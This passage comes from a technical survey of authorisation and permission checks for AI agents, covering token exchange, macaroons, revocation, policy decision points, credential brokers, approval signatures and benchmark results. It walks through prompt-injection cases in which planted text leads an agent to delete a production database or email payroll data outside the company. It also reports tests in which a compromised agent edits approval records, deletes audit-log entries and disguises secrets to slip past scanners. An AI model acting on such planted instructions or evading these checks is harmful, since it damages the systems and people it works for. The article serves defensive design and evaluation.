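| Audience (`aud`) | Agent platform | Deployment tool server |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read tickets, read logs, restart staging, restart production | Restart staging |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 15:00 | 14:01 |

Someone who steals the new token has at most a minute to use it, at one server, for one kind of action. The one-minute lifetime matches an example in the standard. But the standard lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token must be narrower than the old one. A request for several scopes at several services covers every combination, so two scopes at three services make six permissions.

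The deployment tool server can now do its own token exchange before it calls the deployment system. In the resulting token, the tool server is the current actor, and the operations agent appears inside the `act` field as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as a history that the receiving service must not use in access decisions. A company that wants to block AI agents from a system, even when they go through other services, therefore has to enforce this when the authorisation server issues the token.

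The delegation history is also hard to verify, a problem that two drafts address. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path over several exchanges, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, found that different kinds of token represent the actor inconsistently, and proposes giving every token separate fields for the registered client, the person who granted the authority and the party using it.

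### The intersection rule

Podala Narasimha's rule for a tool server that receives both identities is to allow only what the user and the agent are each permitted to do. Zhou and Zhang's idea of a grant for one task adds a further limit. Together they give

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions,

where ∩ means the items that the sets have in common. Suppose there are six permissions in all.

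| Permission | Engineer | Agent | Task 4182 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read staging logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart staging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete production database | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the security team's logs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **5** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

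An agent that borrowed the engineer's password would have five permissions, including permission to delete the database. An agent that used only its own account would also have five, and the engineer could use it to read the security team's logs. If the agent gets only the permissions that the engineer, its own account and the task all allow, it has three. The planted instruction to delete the database then fails because neither the agent's account nor the task allows it, even though the engineer has that permission.

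The rule can't stop misuse of the three permissions that remain. An attacker could still plant an instruction to restart staging every minute. The rule also requires the three sets to use the same vocabulary, which is awkward when one system has a permission to "restart" and another has only a general permission to "write".

The task's permissions are the hardest to determine, because somebody has to derive them from a sentence the engineer typed. Zhou and Zhang describe a design by El Helou and colleagues that selects a token's scopes by how well their meaning matches the task. If a model makes that selection after reading the ticket, the planted paragraph may influence it. Fixing the limits from the engineer's request before the agent reads anything else is safer, but more tasks fail.

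### Enterprise-managed grants

Asking each employee to consent to each tool server becomes unmanageable in a large company. If 500 engineers each used 12 tool servers, they would face 6,000 consent pages, none of which the IT department could see (AI Beat, 2026). An MCP extension for enterprise-managed authorisation, stable since June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider.

1. The engineer signs in to the identity provider, as on any working day.
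2. The MCP client asks the identity provider for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT is a common format for signed tokens.)
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and signs the grant. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes it as a short-lived statement that this user, through this client, may reach this tool server. According to Archestra, a vendor, it also contains the permitted scopes.
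4. The client presents the grant to the tool server's authorisation server and receives an ordinary access token.

The engineer sees no consent page, and an administrator can add or remove access for everyone in one place. WorkOS, another vendor, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting the extension. The extension is built on an OAuth specification, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), which combines token exchange with an older standard for signed grants and was still a draft in March.

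An ID-JAG covers two parts of the intersection rule, the user and the client application, but doesn't describe the task. The engineer also loses a chance to notice an odd request. That loss may be small, since people who see dozens of consent pages tend to stop reading them, but the company's policy then has to be at least as strict as a careful user would have been.

### Permission for one transaction

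A scope is a fixed label, such as `payments:send`, so it can't express "pay this supplier 400 euros". Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let a client send structured details instead. For the restart, these could include the action, the name of the staging service and the ticket number. The authorisation server can show the details to the engineer and put them in the token, and the tool server can compare them with the call it receives. MCP's list of underlying standards doesn't include this extension, so the operators of the client, tool server and authorisation server would have to agree on the fields.

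Transaction Tokens, which are still an IETF draft, protect such details inside a company's network. When a request arrives from outside, the first service exchanges its access token for a short-lived signed token containing the user, a transaction identifier and the request details. Every internal service handling the request then passes the same token along. Passing it on is safe here because the token's audience is the company's whole trust domain and no outside service should accept it. The signature prevents a compromised internal service from altering the request details. The token doesn't prove which service is sending it, so the services still need certificates or something similar.

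This design suits agents poorly because it works best when the details of a request are available to the first service. The engineer asked for a restart of "the service described in ticket 4182", and nobody knew the service's name until the agent had read the ticket. A token issued at the start of the task would have to leave the service unspecified. A new token for each tool call could specify the exact action, but it would contain arguments that the model chose, perhaps under the influence of planted text.

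### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorisation server each time it gives a sub-agent less authority than its own. The holder of a macaroon, a design that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, can narrow its authority without contacting anyone. Macaroons use a keyed hash called HMAC. Anyone with the key and the data can compute the result, but nobody can recover the key from the result.

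1. The deployment tool server has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), and gives it to the operations agent.
2. The operations agent wants a sub-agent to handle staging only. It adds the condition c₁, "service = staging", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It hands over the identifier, the condition and s₁, and keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The sub-agent can add another condition, c₂, such as "before 14:05", and compute s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).
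4. When the macaroon comes back with a request, the tool server starts from K and repeats the whole calculation. It accepts the request if the final signature matches and every condition holds.

The sub-agent can't remove the staging condition, because signing a macaroon without it requires s₀, which the sub-agent can't calculate from s₁. Adding the condition "service = production" doesn't help either, because the tool server requires all the conditions to hold, and no request can satisfy both.

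If P₀ is the set of actions that the original macaroon allows and Cᵢ is the set of actions that satisfy condition i, then after n conditions the holder may perform

Pₙ = P₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

Each further condition can only remove actions from this set. If the operations agent has 12 permissions and passes 4 to its sub-agent, the sub-agent can pass on at most 4, regardless of what text it reads or how badly its model behaves.

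This guarantee holds only if the sub-agent never obtains the wider token. An operations agent that runs its sub-agents in one process with shared memory may expose s₀ to all of them. The tool server must also understand and enforce every condition. Checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so the design is inconvenient when several organisations need to verify the same token.

Later designs apply these ideas to agents. Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific invocations, and CAPMAS, which chooses the scope of macaroons by meaning and then attenuates them. They caution that cryptography can stop later holders from expanding a permission but can't ensure that the original scope was right. SAGA, another design in their survey, separates permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that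 follow. With SAGA, the company could let a supplier's agent open a conversation with the operations agent and still refuse its request for a restart.

Attenuation limits what an agent receives from any one source, but an agent may have several sources. The OpenID Foundation warns of privilege accumulation. If one agent has access to email and another to the finance system, a program that can act as both agents has access to both systems, even if each chain of delegation narrowed permissions correctly. Bounded Agents, a system that Zhou and Zhang also survey, handles such combinations by recording what has happened in a session and rejecting prohibited sequences of actions.

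### Revocation when delegations branch

The simplest way to withdraw permission is to let it expire. The OpenID Foundation recommends tokens that last minutes for most agent operations, but its members have seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents. Cancelling a token early is harder once it has been exchanged for another. RFC 8693 doesn't require the old and new tokens to stay linked, so cancelling the engineer's original token cancels the ones derived from it only if the authorisation server has added a link.

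When agents delegate to other agents, it is less obvious what a cancellation should affect. Suppose a deployment agent and a billing agent both delegate log reading to a shared log agent, which uses a search agent. If the deployment agent withdraws its delegation, a system that cancels everything downstream would cut off the log agent and the search agent, although the billing agent still needs both. If a chain crosses into another organisation, a system that cancels only within its own domain would make the opposite error and miss an outside agent whose authority depended entirely on the withdrawn delegation.

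Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result with a graph G, in which agents are points and each delegation is an arrow, or edge, from one agent to another. Let reach(G) be the agents that a trusted starting point can reach by following the arrows. If somebody withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning those that were reachable before and no longer are. In the example, the log agent is still reachable through the billing agent, so T(e) is empty and no agent loses its authority.

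When several delegations are withdrawn at once, a program must calculate their combined effect. If the deployment agent and the billing agent both withdraw, the log agent should lose its authority. A program that works out each withdrawal separately finds nothing to cancel either time, so the log agent keeps its authority. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. In about 21% of cases, it left at least one agent with authority it should have lost. An administrator is likely to withdraw several delegations together after a key theft, when such a mistake would be most harmful.

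They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of these, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then replayed 1,960 single withdrawals of authority under different rules. Cancelling everything downstream gave the correct result in 35.7% of the replays, and cancelling only within one organisation's domain did so in 49.0%. The second rule failed in all 880 cases where the cancellation should have crossed into another domain.

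VERA's own rule was necessarily right every time, because it computes the definition of the correct answer. The useful finding is how often the simpler rules depart from it. The researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often the errors occur in practice. They found a similar pattern in the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. In the 18 workflow graphs from this code that the method could handle, cancelling everything downstream was wrong for 54.9% of the delegations.

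VERA also lets a service check a revocation without asking a central authority. Each organisation signs the delegations it makes and a list of the ones its agents have accepted, so nobody can make an authorised agent appear revoked by hiding a delegation that is still valid. The check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents. A service needs to run it only when it learns of a revocation, and can use the stored result for individual calls.

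The design doesn't cover how notice of a revocation is delivered. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of calls an agent can still make after a revocation by multiplying its call rate by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delay in delivering the notice. An agent that makes two calls a second, with a five-minute token and a 30-second delay, could make 2 × (300 + 30) = 660 calls. A one-minute token would reduce that to 180.

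VERA assumes that one surviving delegation is enough, which creates a harder problem. The log agent keeps its authority through the billing agent, but it may still be working on a job that the deployment agent gave it before withdrawing its delegation. The company would probably want that job to stop and the billing work to continue. This requires tying authority to a particular path of delegation rather than to the agent as a whole, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy needs a different calculation. Cancelling a token also leaves queued actions in place, so the service that carries them out has to check permission again when it runs them. Zhou and Zhang raise the case of cached data, since cancelling a token does not delete copies that the agent may no longer read.

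## How each action is checked before it runs

A token records a permission that somebody granted minutes or hours ago. Before a call takes effect, software still has to compare it with that permission and stop it if the two don't match. In the early 1970s, computer scientists set out what such a check needs.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the resources they use. Every attempt at access must go through the monitor, which must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify.

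Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included similar rules in their design principles. The first, complete mediation, means that a system checks every access to every object. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses a request unless a rule permits it.

A language model can't serve as a reference monitor. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only text in a prompt, which the model can ignore and other text can override. People also can't verify a model's behaviour by inspecting its billions of weights. The check therefore has to run in ordinary software outside the model. Surapani and colleagues run it when the tool is called, because the user, the agent, the arguments and the target are all available then.

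### Where to put the check

An operator can put the check in the agent's runtime, in a gateway that handles all tool calls, in the tool server, or in the operating system. The check can use different information in each place.

| Enforcement point | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime (the host) | The user's message, the whole conversation, and often the source of each argument | Actions by model-written code that makes no tool call |
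| Gateway | User, agent, tool, arguments, and earlier calls to every server behind it | Calls that take another route, and whatever a tool does after it receives a call |
| Tool server | Its own resources and their current state | Calls to other servers, and the conversation behind the request |
| Operating system or sandbox | The actual files, programs and network connections | The purpose of an action, and its effect on remote systems |

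The runtime has the most information but is the easiest to subvert. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) treats every component that model output can steer as untrusted, including the runtime and the scheduler that issues tool calls. A check in the runtime can catch an ordinary mistake by the model, but it offers much less protection if planted text has led the agent to run code that alters the runtime.

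A gateway runs outside the agent's process and can apply one set of rules to every tool server. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, network settings let the agent reach the gateway but not the cluster's control interface. The control interface then checks each change again. It can examine the content of a request, so it can let an agent change the number of running copies of a service but not set it to zero. The gateway has more context about the session and can refuse earlier, but an agent with a stolen token might bypass it. The agent can't bypass the control interface, because that is where the change happens. The design therefore repeats some rules in both places, though Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works.

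Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, measured what happens when an agent can bypass a check. In Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a system for agents that write code, a small trusted program called a broker handles all the agent's requests for files, programs and network connections, while a sandbox blocks every other route. Commey removed the sandbox, left the broker running, and tried ten attacks in which the agent's process acted without going through the broker. All ten succeeded, allowing the process to read a private key, edit the approval records to approve its own request, and delete entries from the audit log. None succeeded with the sandbox in place.

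A sandbox alone can detect that the agent has connected to the company's mail server, but not whether the message contains a lunch invitation or payroll data. A tool server that handles mail can check the recipient, but has no record of what the agent read from other servers beforehand. A company therefore needs checks in several places, with consistent rules.

### Separating the decision from the enforcement

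Rules are more likely to be consistent if they are kept in one place. Large systems often separate the enforcement point from a decision point, which evaluates the policy. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard way for the two to communicate. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group finished the standard in January 2026.

The enforcement point sends the decision point a subject (who), an action, a resource (the target) and, optionally, a context such as the time. The decision point returns true or false. If the answer is false, the enforcement point must block the request. The answer can also include reasons, worded separately for administrators and users, or a requirement that the user sign in by a stronger method. An enforcement point can send several queries at once and have the evaluation stop at the first refusal.

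AuthZEN doesn't prescribe a policy language, so a company can change its decision software without rewriting its tool servers. Many decision points store no information about users or resources, so the enforcement point must send every fact the policy needs. If it sends the wrong environment or leaves out the agent's name, the decision can be wrong even when the policy is correct.

MCP tool calls aren't in AuthZEN's format, so Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) proposed a mapping called COAZ in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*. A gateway or tool server can use it to translate a call into an AuthZEN request. In an example from their July post *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the user in the token becomes the subject, the tool's name becomes the action, a customer number from the arguments becomes the resource, and the agent's identifier goes into the context. COAZ, which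 is still a draft, provides a default mapping for each kind of MCP message, and a tool can declare its own. A careless or dishonest developer could declare a mapping that omits an argument the permission check depends on, so a company should review mappings together with tool definitions.

Details can also disappear after the decision. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that says only "send mail". The mail service validates the credential without error and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system breaks as

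α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and E gives the effects those controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. In words, the implementation may allow less than the policy permits, but never more.

### A policy for the restart

In the ticket 4182 example, suppose the service to restart is called `search`. At 14:00 the model proposes the restart, and the gateway sends the decision point this request:

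```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "engineer@company.example"},
  "action":   {"name": "restart_service"},
  "resource": {"type": "service", "id": "search",
               "properties": {"environment": "staging"}},
  "context":  {"agent": "ops-agent", "time": "2026-12-04T14:00Z"}
}
```

A short policy, written here in plain words instead of a policy language, could be:

```
By default, refuse.

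Allow when all of these are true:
    the user belongs to the group "staging-operators"
    the agent is "ops-agent"
    the tool is "restart_service"
    the environment is "staging"
    the time is between 08:00 and 18:00

Refuse, whatever any other rule allows, when:
    an agent makes the call, and
    the tool is "delete_database"
```

A minute later, the planted paragraph leads the model to propose deleting the production database. The decision point evaluates the two calls as follows.

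| Test | Restart `search`, 14:00 | Delete database, 14:01 |
|---|---|---|
| User is in "staging-operators" | Yes | Yes |
| Agent is "ops-agent" | Yes | Yes |
| Tool is "restart_service" | Yes | No |
| Environment is "staging" | Yes | No |
| Time is between 08:00 and 18:00 | Yes | Yes |
| The explicit refusal applies | No | Yes |
| **Decision** | **True** | **False** |

The default would have stopped the deletion even without the last rule. The explicit refusal protects against a later mistake, such as an administrator adding a broad rule that lets senior engineers do anything in production.

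None of these tests depends on the wording of the ticket, so more persuasive text wouldn't help the attacker. They do depend on accurate facts, so the gateway should take the user and agent from verified tokens, the time from its own clock, and the environment from the company's list of services. If it copied the environment from the model's output, the model could label a production service "staging".

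The company also has to choose what happens when the decision point doesn't respond. Under the fail-safe principle, the system refuses the action. An outage would then block every restart, perhaps during the emergency the agent was supposed to fix. Muruaga's system accepts this risk and also refuses any action it can't record in the audit log.

### Decisions that go out of date

Suppose the gateway stores the "true" it received at 17:59 to save time, and the agent repeats the restart request at 18:05. The policy no longer allows the restart, but the gateway reuses the stored answer and lets it through. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate to one another, therefore makes each permit valid for one request and one snapshot of the system's state, so any later request needs a new decision. Each decision can also depend on the current security state of agents earlier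 in the chain, so a sub-agent may lose a permission because the agent that gave it the job has come under suspicion.

A fresh decision can still be wrong if it ignores what other agents are doing. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user receives two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the last item.

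Retries are harder to check because, if a shop doesn't reply in time, the agent can't tell whether the purchase went through. Ordinary software gives every attempt the same identifier, which lets the shop recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead form a new plan, split the order or try another shop, so the identifier no longer matches. Withdrawing the agent's permission blocks another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The system should keep the allowance reserved until the shop confirms the outcome, although this can delay useful work.

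### The name checked and the object used

The name of a file or other resource can come to refer to something else between the check and the action. If `cert.txt` is a link to a file of passwords, a rule that protects the password file by name would still let the agent read it through `cert.txt`. Security researchers have studied this gap in file systems for decades and call it "time of check to time of use". Agents make it more serious because text planted by an attacker can lead them to create the misleading names themselves.

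ZTAC's rule is to authorise the object that the operation will use, and then use only that object. For a request to read a file, the steps are:

1. The broker verifies the agent's signature on the request and rejects repeated requests.
2. It follows any links and works out which file the operating system would open. It records the file's internal number, which stays the same if somebody renames the file.
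3. It applies the policy to that file instead of to the name in the request.
4. If the policy requires approval, it shows a person the real target, so a request for `cert.txt` appears as a request for the password file.
5. It opens the file one folder at a time, refuses to follow links, and checks that the internal number matches.
6. It records the result in a signed log.

Programs that the broker starts run in a sandbox with rules from the same policy. Otherwise an agent could write a script to read a file that the broker would have refused to open.

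Commey tested the design with 74 scripted attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents, and assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent. Against the kind of permitted-tool list that many agents use, 66 attacks succeeded. Adding a common type of command sandbox reduced this to 56. Two succeeded against ZTAC, which held another 14 for human review. Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed.

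The protection reduced usefulness. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with 8 requests for approval, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, so ZTAC may do worse against an independent attacker. The paper describes eight flaws that Commey found in ZTAC while building the tests. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the kind of fault that ZTAC was meant to prevent. The prototype has 3,164 lines of trusted code, excluding outside libraries. That is short enough for people to review, but the flaws show that even a small monitor needs to be searched thoroughly for mistakes.

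The restart example can have the same gap. If `search` is an alias and somebody points it at a production server after the policy check, the restart affects production. The tool server should look up the actual machine, include it in the request for a decision, and confirm just before the restart that the alias still points to that machine.

### Brokers that keep the key

Many agents hold the API keys they use. Yu and colleagues call this "authorization by exposure" because letting an agent act means giving it the key.

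A credential broker avoids this. The agent makes its normal call but puts a reference such as "deployment key" where the secret would go. The reference is useless by itself. The broker checks the call, substitutes the real key, sends the request and returns only the result. Podala Narasimha gives this job to the tool servers, which fetch keys from a secret store and never include them in their output.

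A broker that accepts every call from the operations agent is another confused deputy, so it needs evidence that somebody authorised the particular operation.

### Tying an approval to one operation

If a person approves "a restart" and the system records only that, an attacker may be able to use the approval to restart a different service. Yu and colleagues' Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) uses a signature to prevent this.

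1. The agent proposes an operation. Software outside the agent's control puts it into a standard form, o, which includes the credential, the method, the target and a hash of the content.
2. The custodian, a broker that holds the encrypted secret, issues a random value r that works only once.
3. The user's own device displays the operation. If the user agrees, the device signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ means joining pieces of data, and the label identifies the purpose of the signature. A passkey, the kind that people use to sign in to websites, can make the signature.
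4. The device sends the custodian the signature and a key for unlocking the stored secret.
5. The custodian computes β again from the operation it is about to perform. If the signature matches and nobody has used r before, it unlocks the secret, performs the operation and returns the result to the agent.

Changing "staging" to "production" changes H(o), so the signature no longer matches. Using the approval a second time fails because r has expired. The signature check works only if the standard form contains every detail that affects what the operation does. If it left out the environment, the user's signature would cover restarts in both staging and production.

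In tests on one machine with a simulated passkey, the protocol added less than a millisecond per call, not counting the time a person takes to decide. Yu and colleagues prove six of their seven security properties from standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the secret from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, needs special hardware.

Users can sign once for a list of operations or for a standing grant with limits on time and use. Broader grants mean fewer interruptions but leave more room for misuse. SUDP also doesn't check whether an agent should be proposing an operation, so a user who signs a harmful request authorises it.

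Approvals can go out of date like any other decision. One flaw Commey found let an agent get approval for a harmless file and then point the file's name to a sensitive one. ZTAC now ties each approval to the object itself, accepts it only once and lets it expire after ten minutes. A draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026) treats approval as one input to a new policy decision. When an agent tries to make a payment above a threshold, the decision point requires a manager's approval. After the manager approves, the decision point evaluates the policy again before the payment goes ahead. If the company has blocked the supplier in the meantime, the approval doesn't override the block.

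### Consent fatigue

People who are asked to approve every action stop reading the requests. They may click "allow" just to keep the work moving, so their approval provides little evidence that they agreed to the action. NIST warns of this "consent fatigue" and compares it with an attack in which criminals send someone repeated sign-in notifications until the person accepts one. MCP also lets software ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST notes that such a request could be used to collect passwords.

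An engineer who spent 15 seconds reviewing each of 200 calls a day would lose 50 minutes, mostly to calls that read logs and tickets. Reserving approval for rare, high-impact actions should let people give those few the attention they need. Podala Narasimha lets agents read data without asking, requires approval for changes in production, and forbids agents from deleting anything there. Agents can also propose a change for someone to review and merge later, which gives the reviewer more time than a pop-up window does.

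Muruaga's system decides when to ask by giving each action a score,

I = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × data sensitivity.

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and actions that score above a chosen threshold need approval. For example, the weights might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the threshold 0.5.

| Action | Irreversibility | Reach | Sensitivity | Score | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart staging | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.10 | No |
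| Restart production | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | No |
| Delete production database | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.91 | Yes |

With these invented numbers, a production restart goes ahead without approval. With a threshold of 0.4, it would need approval. The formula makes this choice explicit, but the company still has to make it. An attacker could still do damage through many small actions that each score below the threshold.

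Better requests can also reduce interruptions. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions in advance. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and having the agent look for a plan that fits its existing permissions before it asks for more. They also want each request to list the extra access it would give and any less intrusive alternative. Even a clear request can mislead if the agent writes the explanation, because planted text may influence the explanation too. ZTAC shows the agent's stated reason to the reviewer but never uses it in the policy decision.

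### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

All the checks so far evaluate one operation at a time, so they can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted operations, even with better identity checks and narrower tokens. Suppose a personnel assistant has permission to read the payroll, because it answers questions about pay, and to send email outside the company, because it writes to job applicants. If it follows an instruction planted in an application to email the payroll to an outside address, it leaks everyone's salary even though each step is permitted.

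Permissions limit which tools and data an agent can reach, but not how it uses them. An agent that can read payroll data and send email could email that data to someone, because the system checks each permission separately. If separate agents can do the two jobs, the safest solution is for the company to remove one of the permissions. If one agent needs both, the system has to track either the agent's earlier actions or the data.

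### Limits on history and budgets

Muruaga's Bounded Agents system keeps a record of earlier actions. It assigns every tool call a type, such as "read confidential data" or "send externally", and gives each session a set of forbidden pairs of types. If those two types are a forbidden pair and the assistant has read the payroll, the gateway blocks external emails for the rest of the session.

Muruaga proves that, under these restrictions, no sequence of actions that the gateway allows can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that each such outcome requires at least two particular types of action and X contains at least one pair of those types for each outcome. Any sequence that produced a forbidden outcome would include both types of action from some pair in X. The gateway would have refused the second action because the first was already in the history.

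The theorem depends on three assumptions.

- **The list is complete.** Somebody has to think of every dangerous combination. The assistant might copy the payroll into an ordinary document and then send the document, which calls for a rule about three actions in order.
- **The gateway admits actions one at a time.** If two sub-agents act at the same moment, one reading the payroll and the other sending an email, both checks might find an empty history.
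- **The restrictions stay fixed during the session.** A user's declared task can lift a restriction, but only before the session starts, so that text the agent reads later can't do so.

In tests on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks on tool-using agents, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of them succeed. Of the 510 attacks that aimed to cause harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because one permitted action was enough to cause the harm.

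Muruaga also used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. Data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. A separate check that compared each action with the user's stated task reduced successful destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%. Muruaga wrote the restrictions separately for each setting, so the zero is the result to expect from a good list. For a company that forgets one pair, the 39.9% is a better guide to the risk.

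The restrictions also block legitimate work. In 949 AgentDojo tests, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. If the personnel manager asks the assistant to email payroll figures to the company's outside accountant, the operator has to lift the restriction for that session. The list of pairs then won't block an email sending the figures to an attacker's address either.

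The length of a session matters too. An attacker can get the assistant to save the payroll in a note in one session and send it in another, and Muruaga confirms that the system allows this. A permanent history would catch the second step, but after reading the payroll once, the assistant could never email outsiders again.

Budgets limit repetition, which pairs don't address. Bounded Agents sets ceilings on irreversible actions, computing cost and the total damage a session could do. A sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted, so creating sub-agents doesn't increase the allowance. If a session may restart services three times and the operations agent has done so twice, its sub-agents have one restart left between them. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker that stops an agent and calls a person after several failed repairs of the same service. This would stop an agent from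 restarting staging every minute, whether it was following a planted instruction or making a mistake.

### Following the data

Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead of the session. Each piece of data has a label that lists who may receive it, and anything that software makes from the data inherits the restriction. If R(a) and R(b) are the sets of permitted recipients for two inputs, a result that uses both has

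R(result) = R(a) ∩ R(b).

Suppose the personnel team and the outside accountant may receive the payroll, while all employees and the accountant may receive the company's holiday calendar. A report that combines the two may go only to the personnel team and the accountant. The assistant can email it to the accountant but not to an attacker, whereas the list of forbidden pairs would treat both emails the same way. An invitation that uses neither document can still go to a job applicant.

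A second kind of label records how far the system trusts the data. For example, the system could take the name of a service to restart from a public support form, but not the decision to delete a database. This follows the rule that a document may supply facts without having authority. It works only if the part of the system that plans actions does not read the untrusted text directly. CaMeL, one such design, separates planning from data processing. Podala Narasimha suggests a similar division on Kubernetes, where one agent reads untrusted text but cannot change anything, and another plans from the first agent's summaries.

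Labels are hard to maintain inside a language model. Once the payroll is in the model's input, any sentence the model writes might depend on it. A cautious system has to put the payroll's label on everything the model writes afterward, which would also block the applicant's invitation. Keeping the payroll out of the planning model and tracking each value separately reduces this problem, but requires a stricter way of building agents.

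The system also needs exceptions, because some useful tasks require it to release restricted data or act on untrusted data. Whoever can grant an exception can undo the protection. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft may be sent outside the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, but a "yes" from a source without the authority to approve sharing the draft would release the whole document.

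Labels can catch leaks that content scanning misses, if tracking is complete. In the two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent encoded a secret or split it in half, so the scanner no longer recognised it. A label would still apply to the encoded copy and to both halves, but it would be lost if the data passed through a tool that didn't preserve labels.

Histories and labels can't show whether a permitted action is a good idea. An agent might restart the right staging service, with the right permission and no confidential data involved, while an engineer is running a test. Podala Narasimha notes that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful, but that a restart it allows may still be the wrong one.

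## Controlled experiments on permission checks

Researchers test a permission check by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. They plant attacks in the data the agent reads, then count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give its size as 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attack case pairs that task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, and plants text that serves the goal in the file. After the run, a program inspects the simulated bank and records what the agent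 did. The two main measures are:

attack success rate = attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted ÷ all attack cases

task completion rate = ordinary tasks that the agent completes ÷ all ordinary tasks

Neither measure means much without the other, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect security score. The comparison without the check matters too. In one test by Narisetty and colleagues, a small model with no defence resisted every attack in the office tasks. It read the planted text but only answered the user's question, so those tasks couldn't show whether the check worked.

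Some experiments, including Muruaga's AgentDojo tests of Bounded Agents, avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has already misled the model. The assumption is realistic. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which 13 leading models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

### One gateway, fifteen models

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, is a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. It verifies the user's signature on each message, then checks the user's role, the call's arguments and the number of recent calls. The agent cannot read or change the rules for these checks.

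Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email, files and command-line access. Each model faced each scenario five times, and one dangerous call across the five runs counted as an attempt. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. The gateway blocked every attempt.

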